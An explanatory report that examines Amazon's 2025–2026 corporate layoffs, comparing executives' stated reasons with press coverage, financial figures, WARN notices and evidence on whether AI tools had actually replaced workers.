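**layers = log(number of workers) ÷ log(people per manager)**

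With seven people per manager, tripling a workforce from 100,000 to 300,000 raises the number of layers it needs only from about 5.9 to about 6.5. If the number of people per manager also falls from seven to five, the 300,000 workers need about 7.8 layers, nearly two more than the original 100,000 did. So Amazon probably got "a lot more layers" partly by giving its managers smaller teams. Jassy's 2024 target of more individual contributors per manager addressed that problem.

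His argument explains where the layers came from better than it explains why Amazon needed to cut 14,000 jobs in October 2025. The rapid growth had ended about three years earlier, and Amazon had since laid off 27,000 people and met its target for the ratio of individual contributors to managers. It may still have had too many layers, and GeekWire noted a Bloomberg report that Jassy had told colleagues parts of the company remained "unwieldy". But the only reason he gave on the call for acting now was the "technology transformation", which he said made it more important than perhaps ever before to be lean, flat and fast.

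Jassy used the word "culture" to talk about how the company makes decisions, and in his account the extra layers held back the people doing the work. Some journalists misread this as a complaint about the employees. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs*, wrote that the layoffs were about "a mismatched cultural fit". Shibu (2025), in *Amazon CEO Reveals the Real Reason Behind the Company’s 14,000 Job Cuts*, likewise reported that the employees hadn't fitted in with the company's culture.

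### "Not right now, at least"

These five words limit Jassy's denial to the present. In June he had predicted that AI would reduce the corporate workforce over "the next few years", so his October statement that AI was not yet driving layoffs did not contradict that prediction. He may have expected AI to drive later cuts, or he may just have been careful not to rule them out in front of investors.

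The words "not even really" are also softer than a plain "not". Like Nantel's "vast majority", they allow that AI may have played a small part in the October cuts.

Several outlets left the qualification out of their headline, opening or summary, the parts most people read. Axios opened by reporting that Jassy had said the layoffs weren't about AI, and printed his full sentence further down. Shibu's headline for Entrepreneur said the layoffs were "Not Because of AI or Cost Cutting". TheWrap's headline, *Amazon CEO Says 14,000-Person Layoffs Weren't Due to AI or Finances*, also omitted the qualification, but the article's first sentence said more carefully that the layoffs "weren't necessarily" driven by those factors. The summary of TechRadar's *Amazon CEO says recent mass layoffs were due to "culture"* replaced the words between "not even really AI-driven" and "it's culture" with an ellipsis.

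The shorter version of Jassy's statement was still being repeated in January 2026, when a news story on the website of the radio station Pure Oldies 94.1 recalled that he had said the October cuts "weren't driven by company finances or AI". Omitting the qualification makes it seem that he had reversed his June prediction within five months, although he had said only that AI did not explain these layoffs.

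### Was it "not really financially driven"?

Amazon was not in financial trouble. On the day Jassy spoke, it reported quarterly sales of $180.2 billion, up 13% from a year earlier, or 12% excluding exchange-rate effects. AWS sales grew 20.2%, the fastest rate in eleven quarters. Operating profit was $17.4 billion, and would have been $21.7 billion without a $2.5 billion legal settlement and $1.8 billion in estimated severance costs. According to Gizmodo, the shares rose 13% in after-hours trading.

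If the severance charge covered only the 14,000 job cuts, it came to about $129,000 per job. Amazon recorded it in the quarter that ended on 30 September, which suggests planning for the layoffs was well advanced four weeks before employees heard about them.

A profitable company can still want to save money. Reuters' sources had described the plan as partly a way to reduce expenses. Reuters also reported that at midday on the day of the announcement, Amazon's shares were up only about 3.5% for the year, the smallest gain among the seven largest US technology companies. Galetti had written about shifting resources to the biggest bets, and Fortune (2025) pointed out that these include the tens of billions of dollars a year that Amazon spends on data centers and other AI infrastructure.

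Amazon's finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, said on the call that capital expenditure would reach about $125 billion in 2025 and rise again in 2026. Verdict argued that profits did not come close to covering what Amazon needed to invest. But over the previous twelve months, cash from Amazon's operations had covered its capital expenditure and left $14.8 billion in free cash flow, though that was little for a company spending so much.

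If each of the 14,000 jobs cost Amazon $250,000 a year, cutting them would save $3.5 billion annually, less than 3% of the year's capital expenditure but nearly a quarter of the free cash flow. The savings were too small to pay for the data centers but could have noticeably eased Amazon's finances. Jassy may well have been right that money was not the main reason, though his "not really" leaves open the possibility that it was a lesser one.

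### Did Galetti and Jassy contradict each other?

To several journalists, Jassy's answer seemed inconsistent with what Amazon had published two days earlier. Singh (2025), in *It's culture, not costs or AI*, called his explanation surprising and noted that a company blog post had linked the cuts to the rise of AI. Gizmodo described him as "quick to downplay" any connection between the two. Quiroz-Gutierrez compared Jassy's answer with the June memo and Galetti's reference to transformative technology, and asked Amazon about the layoffs, but a spokesperson declined to comment.

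| | Galetti, 28 October | Jassy, 30 October |
|---|---|---|
| Main problem | Layers and bureaucracy | Layers that weaken ownership |
| Where it came from | Not explained | Several years of fast growth |
| Why be leaner now | AI lets companies innovate faster | A "technology transformation" makes speed more important |
| AI doing the work of those laid off | Not mentioned | "Not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least" |
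| Money | Shift resources to the biggest bets | "Not really financially driven" |
| What comes next | More hiring in some areas, fewer layers and "efficiency gains" in 2026 | No forecast of headcount |

Jassy's and Galetti's accounts agree on the main points. Both executives blamed organizational layers, wanted employees to have more ownership, and thought Amazon needed to be leaner during a period of rapid technological change. Jassy's answer is much closer to Galetti's message than to the news stories about it.

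Galetti's and Jassy's explanations differed mostly in emphasis. Galetti named AI when she explained why a successful company was cutting jobs, and she did not warn readers against concluding that it was replacing people. Jassy addressed that conclusion and mostly rejected it. Readers had some reason to be confused, because "AI-driven" can mean that AI does the work or that AI makes a company want to reorganize. Jassy's denial makes sense for the first meaning but is harder to reconcile with the second, given how he ended his answer.

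Neither of them offered anything outsiders could check. They did not say how many layers Amazon had removed, how many of the 14,000 were managers, or which tasks, if any, AI had taken over. Amazon's leaders gave a consistent explanation, but their agreement is not independent evidence that it was true.

### Unions and senators

The labor unions that responded were angry that Amazon was cutting jobs while making profits. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025), which represents workers at Google's parent company, said on the day of the announcement that it was indefensible for Amazon to lay off 14,000 people while admitting that its business was performing well. It said that "running leanly" really meant firing knowledgeable workers and giving customers worse service. Andy Prendergast, national secretary of the British union GMB, made a similar complaint in the union's *Amazon job cuts 'show all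 that's wrong with company'* (2025). Neither union mentioned AI or Jassy's prediction.

Senator Bernie Sanders was concerned with automation, mainly in warehouses. Sanders (2025) wrote to Jeff Bezos on 28 October about a New York Times report that Amazon planned to replace more than half a million jobs with robots. According to Bensinger, Sanders asked what Amazon would do for the workers it replaced with "robots and AI" and whether those it laid off would get sufficient severance. Amazon did not immediately respond to the letter, but it had previously said that its automation was meant to assist workers and create new jobs. Reuters reported that two other senators asked why Amazon was cutting jobs while employing more foreign workers on H-1B visas than any other US company.

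The most direct challenge over the June prediction came on 1 December, when Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Jassy, quoted the prediction and asked what had driven the layoffs. Gallego (2025) asked to what extent AI, other automation or moving work abroad had influenced them, and which functions or types of job Amazon had replaced or consolidated. He also requested a breakdown by business unit, job category and state, with written answers due by 15 December. In a press release, the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego (2025) said that Amazon's leadership had "directly acknowledged potential AI-caused job losses". That was true of the June memo, but Gallego did not mention in his letter that Jassy had since denied that AI was behind the October cuts.

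## How did Amazon explain the January 2026 cuts, and how were they read?

On 28 January 2026, three months after she announced the October round, Galetti told employees that Amazon was cutting about 16,000 more jobs. She again blamed layers and bureaucracy. Unlike in October, she did not mention AI, but many reporters did.

### The "Project Dawn" email

Reuters reported on Friday 23 January that Amazon would start laying off thousands of office workers the following week. Bloomberg's *Amazon Sends Premature Layoff Email to Workers Fearing Big Cuts* (2026) reported that on Tuesday 27 January, some AWS employees received an email about the layoffs and an invitation to a meeting the next morning titled "Project Dawn". The email, signed by AWS senior vice president Colleen Aubrey, said that affected colleagues in the United States, Canada and Costa Rica already knew, but Amazon had not yet told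 them. It also referred to a message from Galetti that had not appeared.

Amazon canceled the meeting almost immediately, according to employees' messages described in *Amazon Flubs Wednesday Layoff With Errant Internal Email To AWS Staff* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Allwork.Space. In the email, Aubrey named the plan but explained little about its purpose, writing only that Amazon made such decisions thoughtfully as it positioned AWS "for future success".

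Galetti's message came the next morning, but she did not say which units would lose jobs. Employees of AWS, Prime Video, the Alexa voice assistant, devices, advertising and last-mile delivery (the final leg to the customer's door) indicated that they were affected, according to ARY News' *Amazon axes 16,000 jobs as it pushes AI* (2026), another Reuters report. Reuters' sources had also named retail and human resources beforehand.

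Most US employees had 90 days to look for another job inside Amazon. Those who found none, or didn't want one, would get severance pay, help finding work elsewhere and, where applicable, health insurance. In other countries the timing depended on local rules. AWS leaders told staff that the company might first have to consult employee representatives in some regions, according to CRN's *AWS Layoffs Hit US And Canada Employees As Amazon Sheds 16,000 Jobs*.

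Amazon had also announced on the Tuesday that it was closing its Fresh grocery stores and Go markets, and about 5,000 retail workers lost their jobs as a result. In the Associated Press report *Some companies tie AI to layoffs, but the reality is more complicated*, O'Brien (2026) counted them separately from the 16,000, who were apparently all office staff.

### How large were the two rounds together?

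The October and January rounds add up to about 30,000 jobs. The workforce shares below are based on the usual figure of 350,000 corporate employees and Amazon's total of 1,576,000 employees at the end of 2025.

| Round | Jobs | Share of corporate employees | Share of all employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14,000 | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| January 2026 | 16,000 | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Both | 30,000 | 8.6% | 1.9% |

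CRN rounded the share of corporate jobs cut to 9%, while Reuters wrote "nearly 10%". Reuters' figure is on the high side, since 30,000 cuts would be 10% only if Amazon had 300,000 corporate employees. The share would be 9.3% using the lower estimate of about 323,000 employees, which subtracts the 2022 and 2023 layoffs.

Reuters called the 30,000 job cuts across the two recent rounds the largest in Amazon's three decades. *Amazon cuts about 16,000 corporate jobs in the latest round of layoffs*, an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, called January's layoffs the biggest since 2023. Both are right, because the January round alone was smaller than the 27,000 jobs Amazon cut in 2022 and 2023, but the two recent rounds together were larger. CRN counted 57,000 layoffs since Jassy became chief executive.

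The corporate workforce may have shrunk by less than 30,000. The October figure seems to have allowed for new hiring, but the January figure seems not to, since Galetti wrote that the reductions would "impact approximately 16,000 roles" and mentioned separately that Amazon would keep hiring. Some of those 16,000 people could also have found other jobs at Amazon within their 90 days.

### Galetti's message

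Galetti presented the January cuts as the rest of the October reorganization. She wrote in the message published by Amazon (2026) that many teams had finished their changes in October, but others "did not complete that work until now".

The totals support her account, since the two rounds together came to almost exactly the 30,000 jobs that Reuters' sources had given in October as the upper limit. She did not explain in January why some teams had needed three months longer than others.

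If both rounds came from one plan, Amazon probably had much the same reasons for both. Any improvement in AI between October and January is then unlikely to be the main cause of the second round, because Amazon had already planned cuts on that scale. The teams that finished late could still have considered newer AI tools when choosing which jobs to cut.

Galetti's reasons in January were "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy", almost the same words as in October. In October, she had also called the current generation of AI "the most transformative technology we've seen since the Internet" and used it to explain why a successful company needed to be leaner. In January she kept the general point, writing that speed and ownership had never mattered more than in "a world that's changing faster than ever", but she did not say what was changing it.

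She also dropped the phrase "efficiency gains", which she had used in October about the changes to come in 2026.

CRN noted that the January message contained "not one mention of AI" and found it very interesting that Amazon was mostly leaving AI out of the discussion. Galetti may have wanted to avoid more headlines blaming AI, or she may have thought AI had little to do with the second round of cuts, so the omission is poor evidence of whether AI played a role.

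### "That's not our plan"

Galetti expected employees to ask whether Amazon would announce "broad reductions every few months". She answered, "That's not our plan." But she said every team would keep evaluating its ownership, speed and capacity to invent, and would "make adjustments as appropriate".

This assurance was narrower than it may have sounded to employees who had kept their jobs. She said only that Amazon did not currently plan a regular series of company-wide layoffs. Individual teams could still cut jobs at any time, and Amazon could make another broad cut later if its plans changed. Reuters emphasized that she had left open the possibility of more layoffs, while CRN understood Amazon to be saying that no large rounds would follow in the coming months.

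Amazon has since made smaller cuts of the kind her wording allowed. *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report* (Millward, 2026) describes a July cut in the company's artificial general intelligence unit, and *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units* (Betz, 2026) describes a December cut of fewer than 1,000 jobs.

### Reporters return to the June memo

Galetti had not mentioned AI, but O'Brien wrote that many people assumed the January layoffs reflected Jassy's June memo. The Inquirer made the connection in its second sentence, saying that Amazon "plans to use generative artificial intelligence to replace corporate workers". This presented Jassy's forecast as a plan, and he had not described it as replacing people. Later, the report described the forecast accurately. It also mentioned pandemic hiring and Jassy's October answer about culture, but left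 out his qualifier, "not right now, at least".

Reuters also gave several causes. An early version of its story, published by Deccan Chronicle as *Amazon Cuts 16,000 Jobs Globally, Second Round of Layoffs in 3 Months*, said Amazon was restructuring after hiring too many people during the pandemic and adopting more AI tools. It mentioned Jassy's prediction and argued that the layoffs showed how AI was changing office work, since AI assistants could now handle tasks from routine administration to complex coding. That is a reason to think AI could replace some office workers, but Reuters gave no example of it having done so at Amazon.

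Some of the January coverage also repeated the earlier confusion about the October round. The Reuters story in ARY News said Amazon had blamed AI and culture for those cuts. ABC News' *Amazon to reduce workforce by 16,000, company says in email to staff* (2026) was more careful. It said Amazon had attributed them partly to a business landscape that AI was changing, and it quoted Galetti directly. Neither report mentioned that Amazon had denied AI was the reason for most of the October cuts.

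The investor Gene Munster was more certain than any of the reporters that AI was behind the cuts. Five days before the announcement, Munster (2026) called AI "the primary driver of a leaner organization" despite Jassy's denial, which he thought showed how hard executives find it to talk about AI's effect on the workforce.

One weakness in Munster's argument is that if a denial counts as a sign that AI was responsible, nothing Jassy could have said would count against it. Jassy had also talked quite freely in June about AI reducing jobs, though it may be easier to predict job losses over several years than to tell particular people that software has made them unnecessary.

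Others suspected that companies were exaggerating AI's role. Two executives at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos that month told Reuters that companies would use AI as an excuse for cuts they were planning anyway. N. Lee Plumb, whom Amazon laid off in January, told O'Brien that a bloated company could cut jobs and credit AI, and investors would then see "a value story".

Plumb's account fits some other companies better than Amazon, since Galetti did not tie Amazon's cuts to AI. Pinterest announced that same week that it would cut up to 15% of its staff, and said it was moving resources to AI. The chemicals company Dow tied 4,500 layoffs to a plan for using AI and automation.

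### Pandemic hiring

DW's *Amazon cuts more corporate jobs in post-pandemic downsize* (Hallam, 2026) mentioned Jassy's forecast but treated the layoffs mainly as a correction after the hiring of the pandemic years. Karan Girotra, a professor of management at Cornell University, similarly told O'Brien that Amazon was still scaling back from its glut of hiring. He was not convinced that AI was the reason Amazon could manage with fewer people.

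Matt McClain, who joined Amazon in 2020 to help predict how many employees it would need, lost his job in the October round. In *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees in major reduction of force* (Nickelsburg, 2026), a report for the Seattle public radio station KUOW, he said that growing quickly takes a lot of people, including recruiters, and that the need for recruiters drops sharply when growth slows. A slowdown can therefore make jobs unnecessary even if nobody hired carelessly. "We actually hired what we needed at the time," he said.

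This explanation is persuasive for recruiters and planners like McClain, but less so for the roughly 2,200 people Amazon laid off in Washington State. According to CRN, they were mostly in technical roles such as software developer, engineer and product manager. The timing also fits the explanation poorly, as it did for the October round, because the rapid hiring had ended years earlier.

Bloomberg's *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026) described Amazon as the latest company to target managers. Galetti's talk of layers suggests the same, but she did not say how many of the 16,000 managed anyone. The list of job titles from Washington also makes it doubtful that the round mostly affected managers, at least in that state. The list doesn't show how many managers lost their jobs, because some people with technical titles lead teams.

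### Money for data centers

Nickelsburg reported that experts saw the repeated layoffs at Amazon and other large technology companies as a way to free capital for data centers. She wrote that these companies had once competed for employees with ever higher salaries but were now competing to build AI infrastructure, so they were saving on staff. The Washington Examiner stated this motive as fact in its headline, *Amazon employees face layoffs as company frees up cash for AI spending*.

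Andy Challenger of the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, whom Nickelsburg quoted, was more cautious. He said that technology companies were under a lot of pressure to make cuts because of their investments, but he found it "a lot less clear" whether they were really replacing jobs with AI. He was talking about the industry in general and did not claim to know how Amazon had reached its decision.

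Galetti's message contains only a hint of this motive. She wrote that Amazon would continue "hiring and investing in strategic areas", which could include AI, but she did not say that the layoffs would pay for this investment. The headline of SiliconANGLE's *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees to prioritize growth areas* (2026) goes further than Galetti did by giving the investment as the purpose of the layoffs.

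Nor was Amazon short of money. ABC News noted that its profits in the quarter to September had risen 38% from a year earlier.

### What Amazon said about AI when asked

Amazon did not respond to Reuters' request for comment on the day of the announcement. It later told O'Brien by email that AI was "not the reason behind the vast majority of these reductions", and again cited culture, layers and ownership. Kelly Nantel had used almost the same sentence about the October round. O'Brien did not report how many jobs, or which ones, fell outside that majority.

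Jassy had seemed to go further in an interview with The Information, a technology news site, in Davos on 20 January, a week before the announcement. According to Nickelsburg, he said Amazon was not replacing laid-off workers with AI. He blamed pandemic hiring for the extra layers and complained, as he had in 2024, about meetings held to prepare for other meetings. Amazon had not yet confirmed the January round, so he was presumably talking about earlier layoffs, though he must have known more were coming.

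### What employees said

Two senior employees, who spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs, told Nickelsburg that when teams shrank, managers now expected the remaining staff to use AI to make up for the missing people. They also shared images of a dashboard on which managers allegedly track how often each employee uses AI tools. Both expected that record to affect their performance reviews, but an Amazon spokesperson denied that the company uses the record in evaluations.

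They said the workforce shrank first and managers then looked to AI to cover the gap, the reverse of the order Jassy had predicted. His statement that AI was not replacing the people laid off could be true as an explanation of why Amazon cut the jobs, even if AI ended up doing some of the work.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile if Amazon's leaders were counting on AI to make up for the lost staff when they decided how many people to cut. AI would then have influenced the layoffs through savings that Amazon expected but had not yet made. But two anonymous employees can't show how the leaders reasoned, and they may not be typical even of their departments.

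Girotra gave a reason to doubt that the savings had already arrived. He said that most of the benefit from AI so far goes to individual employees, who finish their work earlier, and that a company needs time to change its management structure before it can use those saved hours to reduce its workforce. If AI saves ten people four hours a week each, the total is 40 hours, or one full-time job, but the company can cut a job only if it reorganizes the work so that nine people can do it all.

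In the June memo, Jassy had told employees that those who embraced AI and became "conversant" in it would be well placed to have a high impact. Plumb was his team's head of "AI enablement", and he told O'Brien that only five people in the company used Amazon's coding tool, Kiro, more than he did or had reached more of its milestones, but he still lost his job. He was running for Congress at the time on a promise to stop technology companies from replacing American workers with cheaper foreign labor, so he had a political interest in how people understood the layoffs. His dismissal is also weak evidence about the other 16,000, but it shows that enthusiasm for AI did not guarantee keeping a job at Amazon.

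## What evidence is there that AI caused the cuts, or did not?

AI could have led Amazon to cut jobs because it was already doing the work, because managers expected that it soon would, or because the company wanted the money for data centers. Amazon could also have cut the jobs because it had hired too many people and added too many layers of management, which is close to its own explanation.

| Possible cause | What one would expect to see |
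|---|---|
| AI already did the work | Cuts mostly in jobs whose tasks AI can do, measured savings before the cuts, little new hiring for the same tasks |
| Managers cut ahead of gains they expected | Smaller teams with unchanged goals, and pressure to fill the gap with AI |
| Amazon cut payroll to help pay for AI infrastructure | Savings large enough to matter, and cuts to expensive staff and minor businesses whatever their tasks |
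| Amazon had too many people and layers | Many managers and recruiters among those laid off, especially where the company had grown fastest |

Jassy predicted in June 2025 that efficiency gains from AI would shrink Amazon's corporate workforce. The cuts fit that prediction if AI was already doing the work. They would also roughly fit it if managers cut jobs before AI could do the work, as long as the efficiency gains came later.

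### Which jobs Amazon cut in Washington State

WARN notices are the most detailed public record of who lost their jobs, and Washington's are the most useful because Amazon has its main headquarters there. According to GeekWire, the company employs more than 50,000 corporate workers in the Seattle region. That is about one in seven of its corporate workforce, usually given as 350,000. Its Washington notices for the two rounds of cuts list 4,501 jobs, 15% of the 30,000 total. Washington's share of the cuts was therefore about the same as its share of the workforce, so its lists are a reasonable sample, though perhaps not for offices abroad.

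GeekWire found more than 600 software development engineers and more than 500 people with manager-level titles on the October list. It gave fewer exact numbers for January, but CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Software Developers, Engineers, Directors And Managers In Washington* describes the job titles in the January notice.

| Washington State | October round | January round |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate jobs cut | 2,303 | 2,198 |
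| Software development engineers | More than 600 (at least 26%) | Hundreds; the largest group |
| Manager-level titles | More than 500 (at least 22%) | "A significant number" |
| Core product and engineering organizations | No figure | More than half |
| Other jobs affected | Recruiting, human resources, legal, tax, advertising sales, gaming | Business intelligence, sales, marketing, quality assurance, human resources, design |

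The many engineers on both lists are the best evidence in the notices that AI was doing the work, because writing code was one of the things AI did best in 2025. Filings in other states also listed many engineers. NDTV's *Amazon Laid Off Over 1,800 Engineers In Record Job Cuts In October* (2025) counted more than 1,800 across Washington, New York, California and New Jersey, about 13% of the October round worldwide.

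But Amazon employs many software engineers. If they made up a quarter of its office staff in Washington, they were no more likely to lose their jobs in October than other office staff there. Amazon does not publish that share, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company singled out engineers.

The mix of seniority doesn't point clearly to AI either. Coding tools might be expected to replace junior programmers first, since they do the simplest work, but CRN found hundreds of cuts across three grades of software engineer. Schlosser (2026) reported in *Amazon lays off 121 workers across corporate and fulfillment jobs* that a smaller cut in August 2026 also ranged from entry-level engineers to a vice president at one building in Bellevue. Amazon has also kept recruiting beginners, and the head of AWS explained why to Newton in *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*.

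Some of the people who left had been building AI. CRN's January list includes applied scientists and research scientists. After the October round, an applied scientist who had worked on visual search (finding products with a photograph) wrote that the layoffs had "deeply affected" the organization, according to CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Managers, Software Engineers, Scientists And Recruiters*. Amazon more likely cut those jobs because its priorities changed than because software took over the research.

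January's cuts fell more heavily on the core technology teams than October's did, but this may have been because those teams waited to make their cuts. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Gears Up to Ax Thousands More Corporate Employees* (2026) reports, citing people briefed on the plan, that managers could choose to make their cuts in October or wait until the new year. The difference therefore need not be the effect of better coding tools arriving in between.

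### Does this look like a removal of managers?

The October and January layoff lists only partly support Amazon's stated aim of removing layers. GeekWire thought both lists fitted that aim, and pointed to the many people titled "Manager III" or "Senior Manager" in the software and product teams on January's list. CRN also found directors of finance, software development, research science and design. But if the "more than 500" people with manager-level titles on October's Washington list means a little over 500, nearly four-fifths of the people on that list had no such title.

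A cut makes a company flatter only if managers are a larger share of those who leave than of those who were there. Suppose Amazon had 50,000 office workers in Washington before October, and 500 of the 2,303 who left were managers:

| Managers before the cut | Other employees per manager, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One in seven | 6.00 | 6.18 |
| Three in ten | 2.33 | 2.29 |

If one in seven corporate employees was a manager before the October round, the cuts raised the ratio of individual contributors to managers by about 3%, far less than the 15% Jassy had demanded in 2024. If three in ten were managers, the cuts left slightly more managers per employee than before. The actual share is unknown. Morgan Stanley estimated that Amazon had 105,770 managers, which would be 30% of the corporate workforce if they all worked in offices, but many of them presumably run warehouses.

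Job titles also don't reliably show who manages people. A product manager or program manager may have no staff, so the 500 could include people who were not part of any management layer.

IBTimes UK, crediting GeekWire, wrote that mid-level managers at Amazon's levels L5 to L7 had held more than 78% of the eliminated roles. The figure seems to come instead from internal documents that Business Insider obtained. SightsIn Plus reported in *Amazon Layoffs Target Retail Managers, AWS Faces Uncertainty* (2025) that the October cuts fell disproportionately on early and mid-level managers in the US retail division. But L5 to L7 are job grades that also include experienced engineers who manage nobody. The 78% figure is therefore good evidence that Amazon cut many mid-career employees, but much weaker evidence that it cut mostly managers.

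Amazon's explanation is more plausible if bureaucracy means more than management. Program managers coordinate work between teams, and GeekWire found that January's cuts hit them hard. A company that wants fewer meetings and approvals might well start with the people who arrange them. Combining two teams can also make ordinary employees redundant, along with one of the managers. The lists fit a broad reorganization much better than a removal of managers alone.

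### Signs of too much hiring

The cuts to recruiters are easier to explain, because a company that has stopped growing quickly needs fewer of them. Axios' *Seattle braces as Amazon cuts 2,300 jobs locally* (2025) reported that the October cuts hit recruiting and engineering particularly hard, and GeekWire found a significant number of recruiters and human resources staff in the notice. AI could still have been a cause, since IBM's chief executive credited AI agents with replacing hundreds of human resources workers.

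The main weakness of the over-hiring explanation is that Amazon's fastest growth had ended about three years before the October round. Axios offered a partial answer, reporting that the technology industry still had a surprising amount of "hiring hangover" in 2025 and that the correction had been moving slowly since it began in 2023. Companies may reduce excess staff in stages, particularly if they hope enough people will quit. That still doesn't explain why Amazon made such large cuts so late.

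Amazon was also still hiring. The Oregon public broadcaster OPB (2026) reported that Amazon had more job openings in May 2026 than any other company in Washington State, while Microsoft's openings had fallen 46% in a month. A company that just had too many people would be unlikely to advertise so many jobs, so Amazon may have had too many of some kinds of employee and too few of others. That fits Jassy's forecast of a changing mix of jobs, but it also fits an ordinary change of strategy.

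One of OPB's interviewees thought the lack of hiring was a bigger adjustment than the layoffs. A company can respond to a labor-saving tool by leaving vacancies unfilled, which WARN notices don't record. AI could therefore have reduced the amount of office work at Amazon even if all the layoffs had other causes.

### The checkbox in New York

Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers on its WARN form, including Amazon, whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to a layoff. The state also asks employers who tick the box to name the technology.

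HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026) reported in February that more than 160 companies had filed notices since the change, and that Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were among those that had not selected automation. Amazon's notices by then included one for 135 jobs in New York, filed on 28 January, the day of the second announcement, according to the online table *US WARN layoff notices*.

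Taken at face value, the unticked box means that automation did not contribute to the New York job cuts. That goes further than Amazon's public statements, since its spokesperson had denied only that AI was the reason for the "vast majority" of the cuts.

But none of the more than 160 companies that filed the form had ticked the box. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) suggests why employers might leave it blank even when AI played a part. The state added the question without changing the underlying law, so employers may doubt that they have to answer. The wording is also vague, so they may not know whether it means the sole cause or one of several. Amazon's blank box therefore reveals little about whether AI contributed to its cuts.

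### What Amazon's AI tools had achieved by late 2025

If AI was already doing the work, Amazon should have been able to show savings before the cuts. It has published some figures for its programmers that seem impressive at first.

Amazon tracks what it calls the cost to serve software:

**cost to serve software = total cost of delivering software ÷ units of software delivered**

A unit is often one deployment (a release of new or changed code). AWS's *Quantifying the Impact of Developer Experience*, a post by the vice president in charge of Amazon's programming tools, reports that the cost per unit fell 15.9% in 2024. Weekly deployments per builder, Amazon's word for the people who make its software, rose 18.3%, and human interventions per deployment fell 30.4%.

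With deployments per person up 18.3%, Amazon could have made the same number of releases with about 15% fewer people (1 ÷ 1.183 ≈ 0.85). That is a larger reduction than the 8.6% of corporate jobs it cut in the two rounds. So Amazon quite possibly needed fewer programmers for its existing work by the October round.

AI may not have been the reason. The AWS post credits better testing, faster code review, central upgrades and automated releases, much of which needs no generative AI. The two AI tools it mentions are one that helped move programs to a newer version of the Java language and an assistant that answered developers' questions and summarized technical records. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a summary of a talk at Amazon's 2025 cloud conference, gives AI tools more of the credit, but it covers the same 2024 figures.

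The measure could also make a team look more efficient because its software kept breaking. Amazon Science's *Measuring the effectiveness of software development tools and practices* reports that, in five years of data on thousands of small teams, more emergency alerts were associated with lower costs per deployment, because fixing an emergency can mean releasing new code. Amazon's researchers also tried to isolate the effect of AI in that work.

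For that, they followed software teams for nine months and recorded what share of each team used Amazon Q Developer, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Their statistical model was roughly:

**team's speed this week = team's usual speed + company-wide effect of the week + part of last week's speed + effect of AI use and other factors + chance**

Speed here means either deployments or code reviews per person. The model adjusts for each team's usual speed, so that a tendency of fast teams to adopt new tools isn't mistaken for an effect of AI. It also includes a company-wide term to remove changes that affected every team at once. The resulting estimate shows whether a team sped up when more of its members used the tool.

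The researchers reported "early evidence" that Q Developer sped up both reviews and deployments, but they did not publish by how much, so the result cannot show whether AI saved enough labor to justify even one layoff. The model also can't fully rule out the effects of other changes within a team, such as a new manager who encourages both AI use and quicker releases. The researchers warned that combining results from experiments can overstate the true effect.

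Amazon's other claims are about time saved. AWS's *How generative AI is transforming developer workflows at Amazon* credits an AI assistant with reducing the time developers spent waiting for technical answers by more than 450,000 hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 225 full-time jobs, but the labor saved may be smaller because developers can do other things while they wait. Jassy had cited a much larger saving in 2024, of 4,500 developer-years on software upgrades. The post also says AI made it practical to do some modernization that had previously seemed impractical, so Amazon would probably never have paid people to do part of that work.

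They also suggest that coding tools could save only a limited amount of labor, because developers across the industry may spend just one or two hours a day writing code. A tool that halved that time would save 6% to 13% of an eight-hour day. Larger savings would need AI that could also plan, test, review and run software.

Amazon was only beginning to use such tools. It released Kiro, its newer coding tool, in July 2025, three months before the October round of cuts. In November it was still urging its engineers to choose Kiro over other companies' products, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). Jassy has since described a large saving on one project at Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, but one project is weak evidence that AI caused 30,000 job cuts across the company.

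Reports from 2026 suggest that Amazon was still working out how to use AI tools safely. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) described a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a series of failures. Having senior engineers check such changes takes their time. According to People Matters' *Amazon expands internal AI tools to 700+ teams as adoption accelerates*, the retail division was tracking whether AI use led to measurable output.

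Records of how much employees use AI don't measure savings. Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) reported that some staff were automating unnecessary tasks so that managers would see them using AI more.

There is little sign that AI had already taken over the work for most of the 30,000 jobs. Fortune reached a similar view in November 2025, saying it was probably an oversimplification to attribute the October round even mostly to AI replacing people. Programming is the most likely exception, because the efficiency gains there were large and an unknown share of them came from AI.

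### Smaller teams with the same work

Managers could cut jobs without proof of savings if they believed savings were coming. Several employees have described working under that assumption.

The clearest account came from an Amazon engineer in the spring of 2025, before Jassy's June memo. He told The New York Times that his team was roughly half the size it had been the year before, but that managers still expected the same amount of code, with AI making up the difference. Futurism, which retold the interview, also quoted the Harvard labor economist Lawrence Katz, who said things looked like "a speed-up for knowledge workers". The engineer spoke before the later layoffs, so he cannot have been fitting his experience to the story told about them.

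In late November, after the October layoffs, Amazon employees published an open letter with over 1,000 signatures to Jassy and other leaders about the company's use of AI, Fortune (2025) reported. They wrote that the remaining staff had to do more work in less time after recent layoffs, according to AfroTech. A senior software engineer with more than a decade at Amazon said in eWeek's *Amazon Workers Warn Rapid AI Push Risks Jobs, Climate, and Democratic Norms* that leaders were using AI to justify longer hours, tighter deadlines and arbitrary quotas. Other corporate employees told The Guardian that the push to use AI had simply added to their workload, according to Gizmodo.

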